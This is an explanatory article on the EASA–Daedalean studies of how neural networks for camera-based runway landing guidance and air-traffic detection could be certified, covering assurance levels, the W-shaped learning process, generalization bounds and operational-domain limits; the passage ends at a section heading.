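# The EASA–Daedalean studies of neural networks for visual landing and traffic detection

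## The EASA–Daedalean reports and how aircraft systems are approved

The EASA–Daedalean reports are two joint studies, from March 2020 and May 2021, of how a developer could show an aviation authority that a neural network is fit for use in an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the European Union, wrote them with Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016 to build autonomous flight-control software. Both are titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). A neural network is a program that uses numerical weights to compute an output from an input, such as an image. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these weights from example data. The first report used a camera system that guides landings as its example, and the second used one that detects other aircraft. In a companion study for the US Federal Aviation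 Administration (FAA), Daedalean applied the same method to a landing system that it had tested in flight, and published the measurements.

### The three studies

EASA worked with Daedalean under two innovation partnership contracts, which give a company access to the agency's expertise and let the agency study a technology before rules for it exist. The first contract ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and the second from July 2020 to May 2021. Each produced a confidential report and a shorter public extract. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current edition of the second report, lists the first report at 135 pages and its public extract at 104. The second report was 136 pages long, and AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) lists its public extract at 113. EASA and Daedalean reissued that extract in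 January 2024 with one of the appendices they had originally omitted, on the use of graphics processors in aircraft.

Six people from EASA and seven from Daedalean signed the second report. Its principal authors were Xavier Henriquel, a safety assessment expert at EASA, and Corentin Perret-Gentil of Daedalean.

The FAA project ran from September 2020 to September 2021, overlapping with the second contract. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) wrote up the results for Daedalean in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a 140-page report dated November 2021. The FAA released it on 23 May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). Five of its sixteen authors had also worked on the second report. FAA researchers took part in the project and watched the flight tests, but none of them is an author.

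Neither agency made a binding commitment. The second report carries a disclaimer that it is not binding advice and creates no expectation of later approval, and the FAA report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The three studies are best read as a proposal that Daedalean worked out with two regulators. The company stood to gain if the proposal succeeded, and both example systems were its own products.

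### Failure conditions and assurance levels

To get an ordinary aircraft system approved, developers first list its failure conditions, which are the effects that a malfunction could have on the aircraft and the people in it. They then class each condition by severity. A minor condition slightly increases the crew's workload, a major one reduces safety margins, a hazardous one greatly reduces them, and a catastrophic one can destroy the aircraft. The more severe the condition, the rarer it has to be. For large transport aeroplanes, the FAA circular *AC 25.1309-1* sets the limit for a catastrophic condition at one in a billion per flight hour.

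Engineers can estimate such probabilities for a pump or a sensor from how often similar parts break. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever the triggering situation arises, so a failure rate per hour is hard to define and harder to measure. Authorities therefore specify how rigorous the development work must be. Each function or item receives a development assurance level (DAL), from A, the strictest, to E, which carries no obligations, based on the severity of the failure conditions to which it contributes.

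The following table lists the usual limits for large aeroplanes and the usual levels, with examples from the landing system as Balduzzi and colleagues classified them.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour, large aeroplanes | Usual DAL | Example from the landing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | Guidance stops, and the pilot lands by eye |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Guidance is wrong without any warning, and a pilot is flying |
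| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Guidance stops without any warning on an aircraft that flies itself |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Guidance is wrong without any warning on an aircraft that flies itself |

The limits on failure are looser for some small aeroplanes than for airliners. In 1999 the FAA revised its guidance for small aeroplanes so that new safety equipment could reach private aircraft more readily, and held that failure probabilities and software levels different from those of transport aeroplanes were justified. The FAA now sorts small aeroplanes into four classes. In Class I, which covers single-engine piston aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds, the limit for a catastrophic condition is one in a million per flight hour. In Class IV, which covers commuter aeroplanes, it is one in a billion, as for an airliner. The Cessna 182 that carried the landing system in its flight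 tests is a Class I aeroplane, while Cima and colleagues listed Class IV among the intended aircraft for the traffic system. A network that was good enough for Class I could miss the Class IV limit by a factor of a thousand.

The pilot's role matters as much. Balduzzi and colleagues considered two uses of the landing system, advising a pilot and guiding a fully autonomous aircraft. For the advisory use, they assigned DAL C to the guidance and health-monitoring functions and DAL D to runway detection. For the autonomous use, guidance and monitoring both rose to DAL A. The network and its errors are the same in both uses, but the level is lower for the advisory use because the classification assumes that a pilot in clear daylight will look out of the window, notice the mistake and correct the approach. It relies rather heavily on that assumption, since the failure it describes is erroneous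 guidance that "seems correct to the crew".

### Tracing requirements to code

Two industry documents describe the work that an assurance level requires. ARP4754A (ED-79A in Europe) covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C (ED-12C) covers software. Engineers usually draw the sequence in ARP4754A as a V. Moving down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems, then for individual items, then for the software and hardware inside each item. They build at the bottom of the V, then move up the right side, verifying each level against the requirements opposite it.

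Under DO-178C, the software team continues the same chain. They derive high-level software requirements from the system requirements, then use those to develop a software architecture and low-level requirements, from which they write the source code. At each step they produce a traceability report that links every element to the one it came from. A reviewer can therefore trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it, or find the code that fulfils a given requirement. The team then writes tests from the requirements, for normal and abnormal inputs, and runs them on the target computer or an equivalent.

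Finally, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised. If no test reaches a section of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains an unintended function. Stricter assurance levels require finer measures of coverage.

### Why a trained network does not fit

A neural network breaks this chain near the top. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The intended behaviour emerges from the training data, so there is no cascade of written requirements. Nobody can trace the weights to a requirement, because nobody can interpret them.

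In the landing system, for example, one requirement is that the software output the geometry of the runway in the image. To make this more detailed, an engineer would have to specify which patterns of pixels make up a runway edge in haze, in low sun, beside a parallel taxiway or behind trees. Engineers wrote such rules for computer vision before deep learning, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the results were far less accurate than the system needs. So the requirement stays general, and the next level of detail is the network's weights. The network that extracts the runway geometry is a set of four models with about 2.25 million weights each.

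Structural coverage works least well for neural networks because every neuron helps process every input. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. The measure is meant to expose unintended functions, but one image can satisfy it regardless of how the network handles others. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE concluded more generally in 2021 that conventional development assurance is not sufficient on its own for such components. In practice, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), developers often fall back on measuring performance on held-out data.

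Much of the old method still applies, however. The program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic is ordinary software, and developers can treat it under DO-178C. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore split the requirements for an item that contains a network. They assign some to software or hardware, such as computing one result in less than 5 milliseconds. They assign others to what they call data, such as identifying runways at distances between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles, or in images whose brightness lies between 30 and 140. These data requirements govern the design of the network and the choice of images for training and testing it.

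They also went through the DO-178C objectives table by table to work out how each would apply to a neural network. Configuration management and quality assurance apply unchanged. Planning also requires a Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification and standards for data. Where a software team would submit a structural coverage report, a team using a neural network adds an analysis of how well its test data cover the required operating conditions.

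That last addition has to serve the purpose that structural coverage no longer serves, but it is a weaker check. A program has a finite number of statements, and a tool can count which of them ran. There is no complete list of the ways a runway can look from the air, so the developers have to argue that their set of images covers them.

### The landing system and the traffic system

Both of Daedalean's systems use a neural network only for perception. A camera supplies images, and conventional software prepares them. A convolutional network, which passes small filters learned from training data across each image, then extracts the relevant information, and conventional software smooths the results over time. The software before and after the network contains no machine learning.

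The landing system described in the FAA report receives six 12.3-megapixel images a second from a forward-facing camera. A detection network draws a box around each runway in view, and a tracking program links the boxes from one image to the next. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software enlarges its box to three times the size and rescales that part of the image to 128 by 128 pixels. The crop goes to a second network, the runway extractor, which outputs six numbers and an estimate of their uncertainty. Two numbers locate the runway's vanishing point, where its edges would meet in the image. Three are angles that describe how the runway lies in the picture. The sixth is the distance in pixels to the threshold, the near end of the runway.

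Six numbers are needed because an aircraft's position and orientation have six degrees of freedom. A fixed formula converts these numbers into the position and orientation, using the runway's width from a database. Without the width, a small runway nearby and a large one far away could produce the same picture. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm, then combines successive noisy measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. The final output is the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the intended glide path. Pilots get similar information from a radio-based instrument landing system, but that needs equipment on the ground.

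The designers decided against having the network predict the runway's four corners because trees or weather can hide a corner, and because a small error in a corner's position causes a large error in the computed altitude. The parameters they chose also let the software draw the estimated runway outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway, the computed position is right too, provided the database has the correct width.

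The traffic system is meant to supplement the collision-avoidance equipment already on board, which depends on other aircraft carrying compatible equipment. Cima and colleagues describe a version with one camera fixed to the nose. Conventional software masks out any part of the aircraft itself, normalizes the colours and cuts each 12-megapixel image into about fifty tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. For each tile, the network returns a box for each airborne object it detects, with confidence values for categories such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft and drone, and for no object. In one of the report's examples, the values are 0.45 for a fixed-wing aircraft, 0.45 for a rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object, which means 90 per cent confidence that an object is present, split evenly between the two types.

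A tracking program turns these detections into tracks. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the program does not report until further detections confirm it. The program extrapolates a confirmed track through images in which the network misses the object, and deletes it if no more detections arrive. About once a second, the system reports the confirmed tracks with estimates of relative position, size and time to collision. Researchers have built learned trackers, but Cima and colleagues used conventional code because it makes the safety analysis easier. This limits the approval problem to the network, which remains as hard to approve as before.

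### The W-shaped process

For the network itself, the first report proposed what EASA and Daedalean called the W-shaped process, which adds a second V, for data and learning, to the V of conventional development. The aim is learning assurance, which consists of planned activities meant to show that a learned component meets its requirements and performs as well on new data as on the data used to develop it. When EASA announced the first report, it called the process a future "key enabler" for approving machine learning in safety-critical applications. Developers still start from it. For example, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses an extended version for a network that replaces the advisory table of a collision-avoidance system.

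Like any development under ARP4754A, the process starts with requirements, at the top left of the W. This step must produce the requirements for the item that contains the network, including a description of the operational domain, which is the weather, light, distances, angles and runway types in which the system is meant to work.

The next step is data management. The developers must identify the space of possible inputs and a probability distribution over it, since a system meets some conditions much more often than others, and they must justify this description. They then produce three independent datasets: a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set for estimating the performance of the network finally chosen. Each image needs an accurate label, such as the true position of the runway edges. The developers must also design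 a way to check during operation whether an input resembles these data, called out-of-distribution detection. They should tightly control access to the test set, and ideally a separate team builds it from the written requirements alone. If two teams collect noticeably different images from the same requirements, the requirements were ambiguous.

Before training starts, in a step called learning process management, the developers choose the error measures and their target values, which must follow from the system requirements. They also choose the network designs to try, the training settings and any artificial alterations of the images, and set up the computers and software for training. Setting the targets in advance prevents the developers from adjusting them to match whatever the network achieves.

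Model training, at the bottom of the left-hand V, produces a single trained network and a record of how the developers arrived at it. The developers train on one dataset, evaluate on the validation set, change something and try again. Each round leaks information from the validation set into the choice of network, so good validation results become weaker evidence, and nobody may use the test set during training. The record must show that no test images got into the other two sets, that the error measures and targets stayed the same throughout, and what each experiment was for.

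In learning process verification, the middle peak of the W, the developers evaluate the chosen network on the test set. They must report how far its error there differs from its error in training and validation. They also look for patterns in the mistakes, which the safety assessment will need, and study how the output responds to small disturbances of the image. Cima and colleagues later called the first report's description of this step "somewhat misleading", because readers could think the step included the repeated rounds of training and validation. The distinction matters because a team that went back and forth between training and the test set would soon have no unused data left.

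The right-hand V begins with model implementation. Until then, the network has run on the developers' machines, usually with graphics processors and commercial software. This step adapts it for the aircraft's computer, which often means converting its format and simplifying its arithmetic. Because the conversion can change the network's outputs, the next step, inference model verification and integration, repeats the evaluation on the converted network. It also produces evidence on running time and memory use, and an analysis of how the network's errors pass through the filters and trackers that follow it.

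In the second-to-last step, independent data and learning verification, reviewers check the whole process to confirm that the developers kept the test set separate, that the data match the requirements, and that no unexplained difference remains between the trained network and the one on the aircraft. The first report called this step "data verification". The last step, requirements verification, is again part of conventional development and shows that the item as a whole meets the requirements set at the start.

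Teams may return to an earlier step, for example to collect more training images if the errors are too large. After repeating the later steps, they have to assess whether doing so has undermined any of the evidence, in particular whether the test set is still independent.

### The claim the process has to support

EASA (2021) stated that the first project had shown the use of neural networks in safety-critical applications to be feasible. The W-shaped process alone cannot show this, because a team could carefully complete and document every step and still have a network that fails at the next airfield. In conventional development, the records count as evidence because a reviewer can follow the connections between requirements, code and tests. With a network, they count only if good results on a finite set of images indicate how it will perform on images that nobody has collected.

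Balduzzi and colleagues say explicitly that the process exists to justify this inference from performance in development to performance in operation. The inference depends on three conditions. The average error on the assessment data must be close to the expected error on new images from the same distribution, and a generalization bound would limit the gap between the two with a given confidence. The images that the camera takes in flight must come from that distribution, and the aircraft's computer must run effectively the same network. Even then, the result is an average error per image, while the authorities set their limits in dangerous failures per flight hour. The reports had to support the claim that the performance a developer measures on the ground will hold in the air, at a level that those limits allow.

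## What learning theory guarantees about images the network has not seen

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model's error on known data predicts its error on new data. The EASA–Daedalean reports use it to support the first condition of their argument, that the average error on the assessment images is close to the expected error on new images from the same distribution. Its results are inequalities with stated assumptions, so anyone can put numbers into them. For a network as large as the one in the landing system, only some of these inequalities give a useful guarantee.

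### Loss, error and the generalization gap

The FAA report uses the first report's definitions. A function f assigns the correct answer f(x) to every image x. In the landing system, f(x) is the set of six numbers that describe the runway's geometry. Training produces a model that approximates f. Developers score the model with a metric, which most of the literature calls a loss, that is small when the model's answer is close to the correct one. For a single quantity, the loss could be the squared difference between the two answers. It could also be 0 when the model's answer is within tolerance and 1 otherwise, so that the average loss is an error rate.

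The in-sample error is the average loss over a finite dataset of n images:

in-sample error = (loss on image 1 + … + loss on image n) / n

The expected error is the average loss over all the images the system could meet, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows that distribution exactly. The generalization gap is the difference between the two, and a generalization bound is a statement of this form:

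with probability at least 1 − δ, expected error ≤ in-sample error + ε

Here ε is the largest gap that the bound allows, and δ is the chance of drawing a dataset for which the inequality fails, not the chance that the network makes a mistake. If δ is 0.001 and a thousand teams each collect a dataset in the same way, the inequality will fail for at most one of those datasets on average.

Balduzzi and colleagues write each recorded label as f(x) plus a small error, because annotators and sensors are imprecise, and they require these errors to be minimal and to average zero. This requirement matters because developers compute the in-sample error against the labels, while the expected error is defined against the truth. If annotators consistently mark the runway threshold two pixels too low, a network can learn to do the same. It will then score almost perfectly on every dataset labeled this way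 while being two pixels off everywhere, and no generalization bound will detect the error.

The same authors distinguish the generalization gap from the simpler difference between the error on the test set and the error on the training and validation sets. A large difference suggests overfitting, in which the network memorizes details of its training images. But both errors are measured averages, and inferring the expected error from them requires a further argument.

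### Bounds from a test set

The simplest such argument treats the network as a coin. Suppose the developers fix the network first and then run it on n independent test images, with a loss between 0 and 1. The n losses are then independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is the expected error. Estimating that mean is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, and the network's internal structure plays no part in it. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability that the average misses the mean by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound:

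gap ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test images and a δ of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.0195. A network that errs on 1 per cent of the test images therefore has an expected error rate below about 3 per cent. To bring the gap down to 0.001, the developers need about 3.8 million images, because the bound is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. Increasing the confidence takes much less data. With the same 10,000 images, lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion only widens the gap to 0.033.

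Balduzzi and colleagues estimated how long it would take to collect and label this much data. At six images a second, collecting a million images takes 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and a team of 20 professional annotators would need roughly six weeks to label them. At these rates, 3.8 million images would take about 176 flight hours and 23 weeks of annotation. That is expensive, but well within the budget of an aircraft programme.

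The formula assumes that no single loss exceeds 1. If a loss can reach a larger value C, the bound grows by a factor of C. For an angular error of up to 10 degrees, the bound for 10,000 images is 0.195 degrees instead of 0.0195.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires far more trials than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for losses as variable as those of a network that is wrong half the time. The error count of a network that almost never fails hardly varies. If the test shows no failures, developers can calculate the bound directly. With a true failure rate of p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below one in a million, developers need this probability to be at most 0.05. That takes about 3 million trials without a failure, compared with 1.5 trillion under Hoeffding's inequality. If one failure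 occurs, the direct calculation requires about 4.7 million trials.

For the landing network, Balduzzi and colleagues used another inequality. They divided each of the six errors by the network's own uncertainty estimate and assumed that the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gap in the mean error is then at most √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. With σ below 5, a million test images and a total failure chance of one in 10 million, shared among twelve such statements, this limit is about 0.029. The normal assumption lets them handle errors that have no upper limit, but it is weakest for large errors, and their own plots depart from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes. Because positive and negative errors can cancel out in the mean, they also needed a second bound for the variance.

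### Comparing several models on one test set

All these calculations require the developers to finalize the network before they use the test set. Otherwise they may pick a network because it happened to do well on those images. In their correction to the first report, Cima and colleagues still allowed a team to test several finished models, but wrote that such tests must be "carefully controlled" to preserve the guarantees.

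How much control this takes follows from the mathematics. If a team tests M models, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, since the team may choose any of them. The chance that at least one of M statements fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each statement may fail with probability δ/M at most. The bound becomes:

gap ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) give the one-sided version, which has M/δ in place of 2M/δ. They point out that M drops out if the network does not depend on the test data.

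The bound depends on the logarithm of M, so testing more models loosens it only slightly if the team fixes all of them beforehand. It loosens much more if the team looks at each score before designing the next model. With 10,000 images, the number of errors can take 10,001 values, and each could have led the team to build a different model. The bound has to cover every model the team might have built, and that number grows by a factor of about 10,000 with every round. The table shows the bounds for 10,000 test images and a δ of 0.001.

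| Models tested | Gap if the team fixed all models beforehand | Gap if each model depended on the earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.68 |

The last column gives the worst case. Actual teams seldom exploit a test set so thoroughly, but this argument can't guarantee a smaller gap, and after a hundred rounds its guarantee is almost useless. A simple remedy is to tell the developers only whether each model passed. Each round then has two possible outcomes instead of 10,001, and the worst-case gap after a hundred rounds is only about 0.06. An independent team that holds the test set, as the W-shaped process recommends, could enforce this rule.

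### Independence and averages

EASA said the first project had addressed the risks of machine learning under "certain assumptions" and for one specific use case. The bounds assume that the test images are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the images in flight. Whether flight data match the development data is an empirical question, which the reports treat under data coverage.

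Test images from the same approach are not independent. A camera that takes six images a second records the same runway in the same light hundreds of times during one approach, and if the network misjudges one image, it will probably misjudge the next. Suppose that 10,000 test images come from 100 approaches, and that the network is either right on every image in an approach or wrong on every one. The developers then have 100 independent trials, and the bound is 0.195 instead of 0.0195. Real approaches fall between this case and full independence. To use the formula correctly, developers have to estimate how quickly the errors become unrelated, or count approaches instead of images. The estimate that a million images would take 46 flight hours has the same problem. At six images a second, those images provide far fewer than a million independent trials. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that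 flying 9 hours at 30 images a second would yield the same number of images with less diversity.

Runways create a similar dependence at a larger scale. If all the test approaches lead to the same 20 runways, more flights improve the estimate for those 20 but add little information about others. For a claim about any runway in the operational domain, the natural unit is the runway, so the developers need a random sample of runways.

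The bounds also apply to the average error over images. A network with an expected error rate of 1 per cent over a thousand equally common runways could be wrong on every image of ten of them. A pilot based at one of the ten would then get bad guidance on every approach, even though the network's average error met the guarantee. The landing network did have biased errors on one runway. Developers can seek a guarantee for each runway, but this needs far more data. With 10,000 images spread evenly over 100 runways, each runway has 100 images, and a bound that holds for all 100 runways at once leaves a gap of about 0.25. That bound would also cover only the runways in the test set.

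The bound limits the average loss, so what it guarantees depends on how the developers define the loss. An average error of half a pixel can include a few errors of fifty pixels. If the developers define the loss as 1 when the error is large enough to be dangerous and 0 otherwise, the bound limits the frequency of dangerous errors, which is closer to what a safety assessment needs. That frequency should be very low, however, and showing that it is takes millions of trials.

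### Bounds from the complexity of the model

The older and larger part of the theory bounds the gap between a network's expected error and its error on the training data, without using a test set. Because training selects the network for doing well on those data, the bound must cover every network that training could have produced, and M becomes the number of possible settings of the weights.

Each of the four models in Daedalean's runway extractor has about 2.25 million weights. If a computer stores each weight in only 8 bits, one model has 18 million bits and M is 2 to the power of 18 million. With a million training images and a δ of 0.001, the formula gives a gap of about 2.5. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound provides no information, and theorists call it vacuous.

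Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better way of counting, which they published in 1971. Two networks with different weights may sort a given set of images into two classes in exactly the same way, and the bound only has to count different sortings. The VC dimension d of a family of models is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort in every possible way. A family that can sort a million images in every possible way can fit any labels on them, including random ones, so a perfect fit would be no evidence of learning. For n images, the standard VC bound is:

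gap ≤ √( (8/n) · ln( 4((2n)^d + 1) / δ ) )

The VC bound holds for any distribution and any training method because it covers the worst case for both. For typical neural networks, the VC dimension is at least about as large as the number of weights. With a VC dimension d of one million, n equal to one million training images and a δ of 0.001, the bound is about 10.8. A sharper count of the sortings reduces it to about 3.7, which is still vacuous because it is above 1. With the original formula and the same d and δ, the bound falls below 1 only at about 156 million images and reaches 0.1 at about 20 billion.

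The most successful alternative is PAC-Bayes theory. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", that is, correct within ε with probability 1 − δ.) Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. After training, the analyst describes the result as a second distribution, the posterior Q, for example the trained weights with some random noise added. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q away from P. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the classic theorem, which for a loss between 0 and 1 reads:

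gap ≤ √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. If the network works equally well when noise is added to its weights, Q can be broad, which keeps the divergence small and the bound tight even for a large network. Keeping the divergence small enough is demanding, though. With a million images and a δ of 0.001, it can be at most about 20,000 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) if the bound is to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. For one of the runway extractor's models, that is roughly a hundredth of a bit per weight.

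PAC-Bayes bounds usually cover a randomized network, which draws new weights from Q for each image. An aircraft computer would run one fixed set of weights, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Compression is another way to use the same idea. If a network still works after being compressed to a short file, the bound only has to cover the possible files of that length. The bound then applies to the compressed network instead of the original, which is the usual complaint about this approach. This matters less in aviation because, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, engineers may have to compress the network anyway to run it on the aircraft's computer.

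Airbus supported one attempt to use PAC-Bayes theory for certification. In his Toulouse doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, Vidot (2022) bounded the error of a model when random disturbances alter its inputs, and presented the result as consistent with EASA's first guidance. The bound covers the average over the disturbances, not the worst of them. His experiments combined the votes of many simple models on small tasks, such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, that are much simpler than detecting a runway in haze.

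### Bounds for vision networks in 2025 and 2026

Bounds of this type have improved greatly since the reports. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous one for a modern network in 2017. Balduzzi and colleagues cited a 2019 bound by Zhou and colleagues for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. That bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5 per cent for a network that reached 65 per cent on validation data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that by 2022 a better compression method guaranteed an error rate of at most 40.9 per cent on ImageNet for a network called MobileViT. It also notes that most such results hold only for randomized or compressed networks.

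Bazinet and colleagues recently got around this restriction by training a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, for which a tight bound exists. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires new images but no labels. This would suit a company like Daedalean, because labelling a million images takes 20 people six weeks, while collecting them takes 46 flight hours. The method places no restriction on the original network, and Bazinet and colleagues tested it on several, including an 18-layer image classifier.

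The tightest guarantees for vision come from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*. A network's last internal layer represents each image as a list of numbers, and they classify a new image by the labels of the images with the most similar lists. This nearest-neighbour rule has no weights of its own. Using DINOv2, a large vision network that others had trained, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 23.1 per cent on ImageNet, against a measured 20.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they guaranteed at most 1.4 per cent, against a measured 0.9 per cent.

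These two results are test-set bounds. Göring and colleagues assume that DINOv2 does not depend on the target images, set aside about 10,000 of them, count the errors and apply an inequality for coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same 10,000 ImageNet images and allowing for the seven versions of the rule that they tried, gives a bound of 22.5 per cent, slightly better than their 23.1. On CIFAR-10 their inequality is clearly better, because it accounts for the smaller variance of a low error rate.

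For networks trained from scratch, the bound needs two more terms, which are how often the nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with the network and how much the network's answers change when a fifth of the training data is left out. The guaranteed upper limits on error are then 12.4 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 44.6 per cent for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The smallest gap between guaranteed and measured error on CIFAR-10 was 8 percentage points. A plain Hoeffding bound on CIFAR-10's 10,000 labelled test images leaves a gap of 1.2 points at 95 per cent confidence.

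Complexity bounds are thus no longer vacuous for medium-sized vision networks, but a modest test set still gives a tighter bound. All of these results concern benchmarks on which an error rate of several per cent is normal. None comes near the error rates that a safety assessment of a landing system would need, or measures runway geometry.

### The case for using the bounds, and the looseness objection

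The main argument for generalization bounds as certification evidence is that they give reviewers a specific claim to check, whereas "the network performed well in testing" leaves open how well it will perform next time. A bound specifies a loss, a number of images, a confidence level and the largest gap between the error on those images and the expected error on new ones. A reviewer can redo the arithmetic and then question each assumption, for example by asking how many separate approaches the images came from or how often the developers consulted the test set. A team can also start from the error rate that the system requirements allow and calculate how many images it needs before collecting any.

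Critics answer that the bounds are too loose to be useful. Walker and Lomuscio write that the number of test points needed for interesting bounds is "often impractical even for small problems". The objection is strongest against complexity bounds. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for EASA by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, updated the first report's classification of generalization bounds with newer methods. It lists misunderstanding these bounds among the common pitfalls in machine learning, because some complexity measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalization. A developer who picked the network with the smaller value could therefore end up with the one that generalizes worse.

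Balduzzi and colleagues concede that classical VC bounds are vacuous for deep networks and that the newer complexity bounds are much weaker than what anyone can show with a test set. They recommend using a large test set for the actual performance guarantee, and complexity bounds during development to check for overfitting or a needlessly complex design. They compare test-set bounds to dynamic verification of ordinary software, which runs the program, and complexity bounds to static verification, which analyses the code without running it. They argue that both would remain worthwhile even if complexity bounds became tight. A test-set bound can show that a network generalizes but doesn't explain why.

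The first half of this reply is sound, and the results of 2026 support it. The comparison with static verification is too generous to complexity bounds. Static analysis can prove that a program never makes a certain kind of error, such as dividing by zero. A complexity bound that allows an error rate of 95 per cent, or even 12 per cent, rules out very little, and the difference between training and validation error is a much simpler warning sign of overfitting. Balduzzi and colleagues also did not put the second half into practice, because they only had time to calculate the test-set bound.

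The reply also does not answer the more serious objection that even a tight bound covers only an average under the stated assumptions. A team can make ε as small as its budget allows and still not know how the network performs on a particular runway or in weather that the test images do not include. For rare failures, the number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many independent approaches.

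Walker and Lomuscio propose to reduce the amount of data needed by combining tests with formal verification, which can prove that a network gives the right answer everywhere in a small region around a test image. If such proofs cover a known share of the probability, fewer errors remain possible and the bound tightens. But the gain is limited. With 10,000 test images and a δ of 0.001, proofs that cover 90 per cent of the probability reduce their one-sided gap from 0.0186 to 0.0135. Proofs for the whole input space would reduce it only to 0.0131, because the formula is not exact in that case. Walker and Lomuscio also assume that the developers know how much probability the verified regions contain. For camera images, the developers would need to know the distribution of the images, which nobody can write down.

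## Matching the data to the conditions of flight

Developers don't know the distribution of the camera's images, but they can describe the conditions in which the camera will take them. The EASA–Daedalean reports use this description, the operational domain, in place of the distribution. The argument that images in flight will resemble those used on the ground has five steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

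1. The developers state the operating conditions. If they leave out a condition that aircraft meet, nobody collects images of it, and the error measured on the ground does not apply to it.
2. They turn the conditions into parameters with numerical limits. If a limit is vague, such as "good light", two teams will collect different images, and no program can check the limit in flight.
3. They collect images across the whole range. If part of it stays empty, nobody knows how the network behaves there.
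4. They show that the images cover the range in the proportions expected in operation. Otherwise the average error on the data can be higher or lower than the average error in service.
5. The aircraft rejects images from outside the range. Otherwise the system goes on giving guidance in conditions for which nobody has shown that it works.

### The stated limits

Both of Daedalean's systems are for daytime flight in visual meteorological conditions, meaning weather clear enough for pilots to fly by looking outside. The table lists the main limits in the two concepts of operations.

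| Condition | Landing system | Traffic system |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 100 to 2,300 ft | 300 ft to at least 15,000 ft |
| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway | At least 10 m from the other aircraft |
| Pitch | Up to 20° | Up to 30° |
| Roll | Up to 30° | Up to 60° |
| Sun | More than 5° above the horizon | From 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset |
| Field of view | Whole runway in the image | 66° high, 220° wide |
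| Approach path | Glide slope 2.5° to 8°, up to 5° to the side of the centreline | Not applicable |
| Angle between camera and runway | Up to 30° | Not applicable |
| Visibility | At least 4 km | No figure |

For the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues add that the runway must be listed in the database and have a hard surface and clearly visible centreline and number markings. A runway with snow on its markings is therefore outside the domain. The system must not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway. The system is not meant to choose between parallel runways or to guide an aircraft without engine power. An aircraft flying at 90 knots crosses the permitted range of distances in 68 seconds.

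The traffic system's limits are less complete. They include a minimum distance to the other aircraft, but no maximum distance and no minimum size in the image. Cima and colleagues print a photograph in which a helicopter takes up one pixel out of 12 million. The limits do not specify whether the system should detect the helicopter, so if it failed to, a test team could not decide whether to count that as a miss.

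### Turning conditions into numbers

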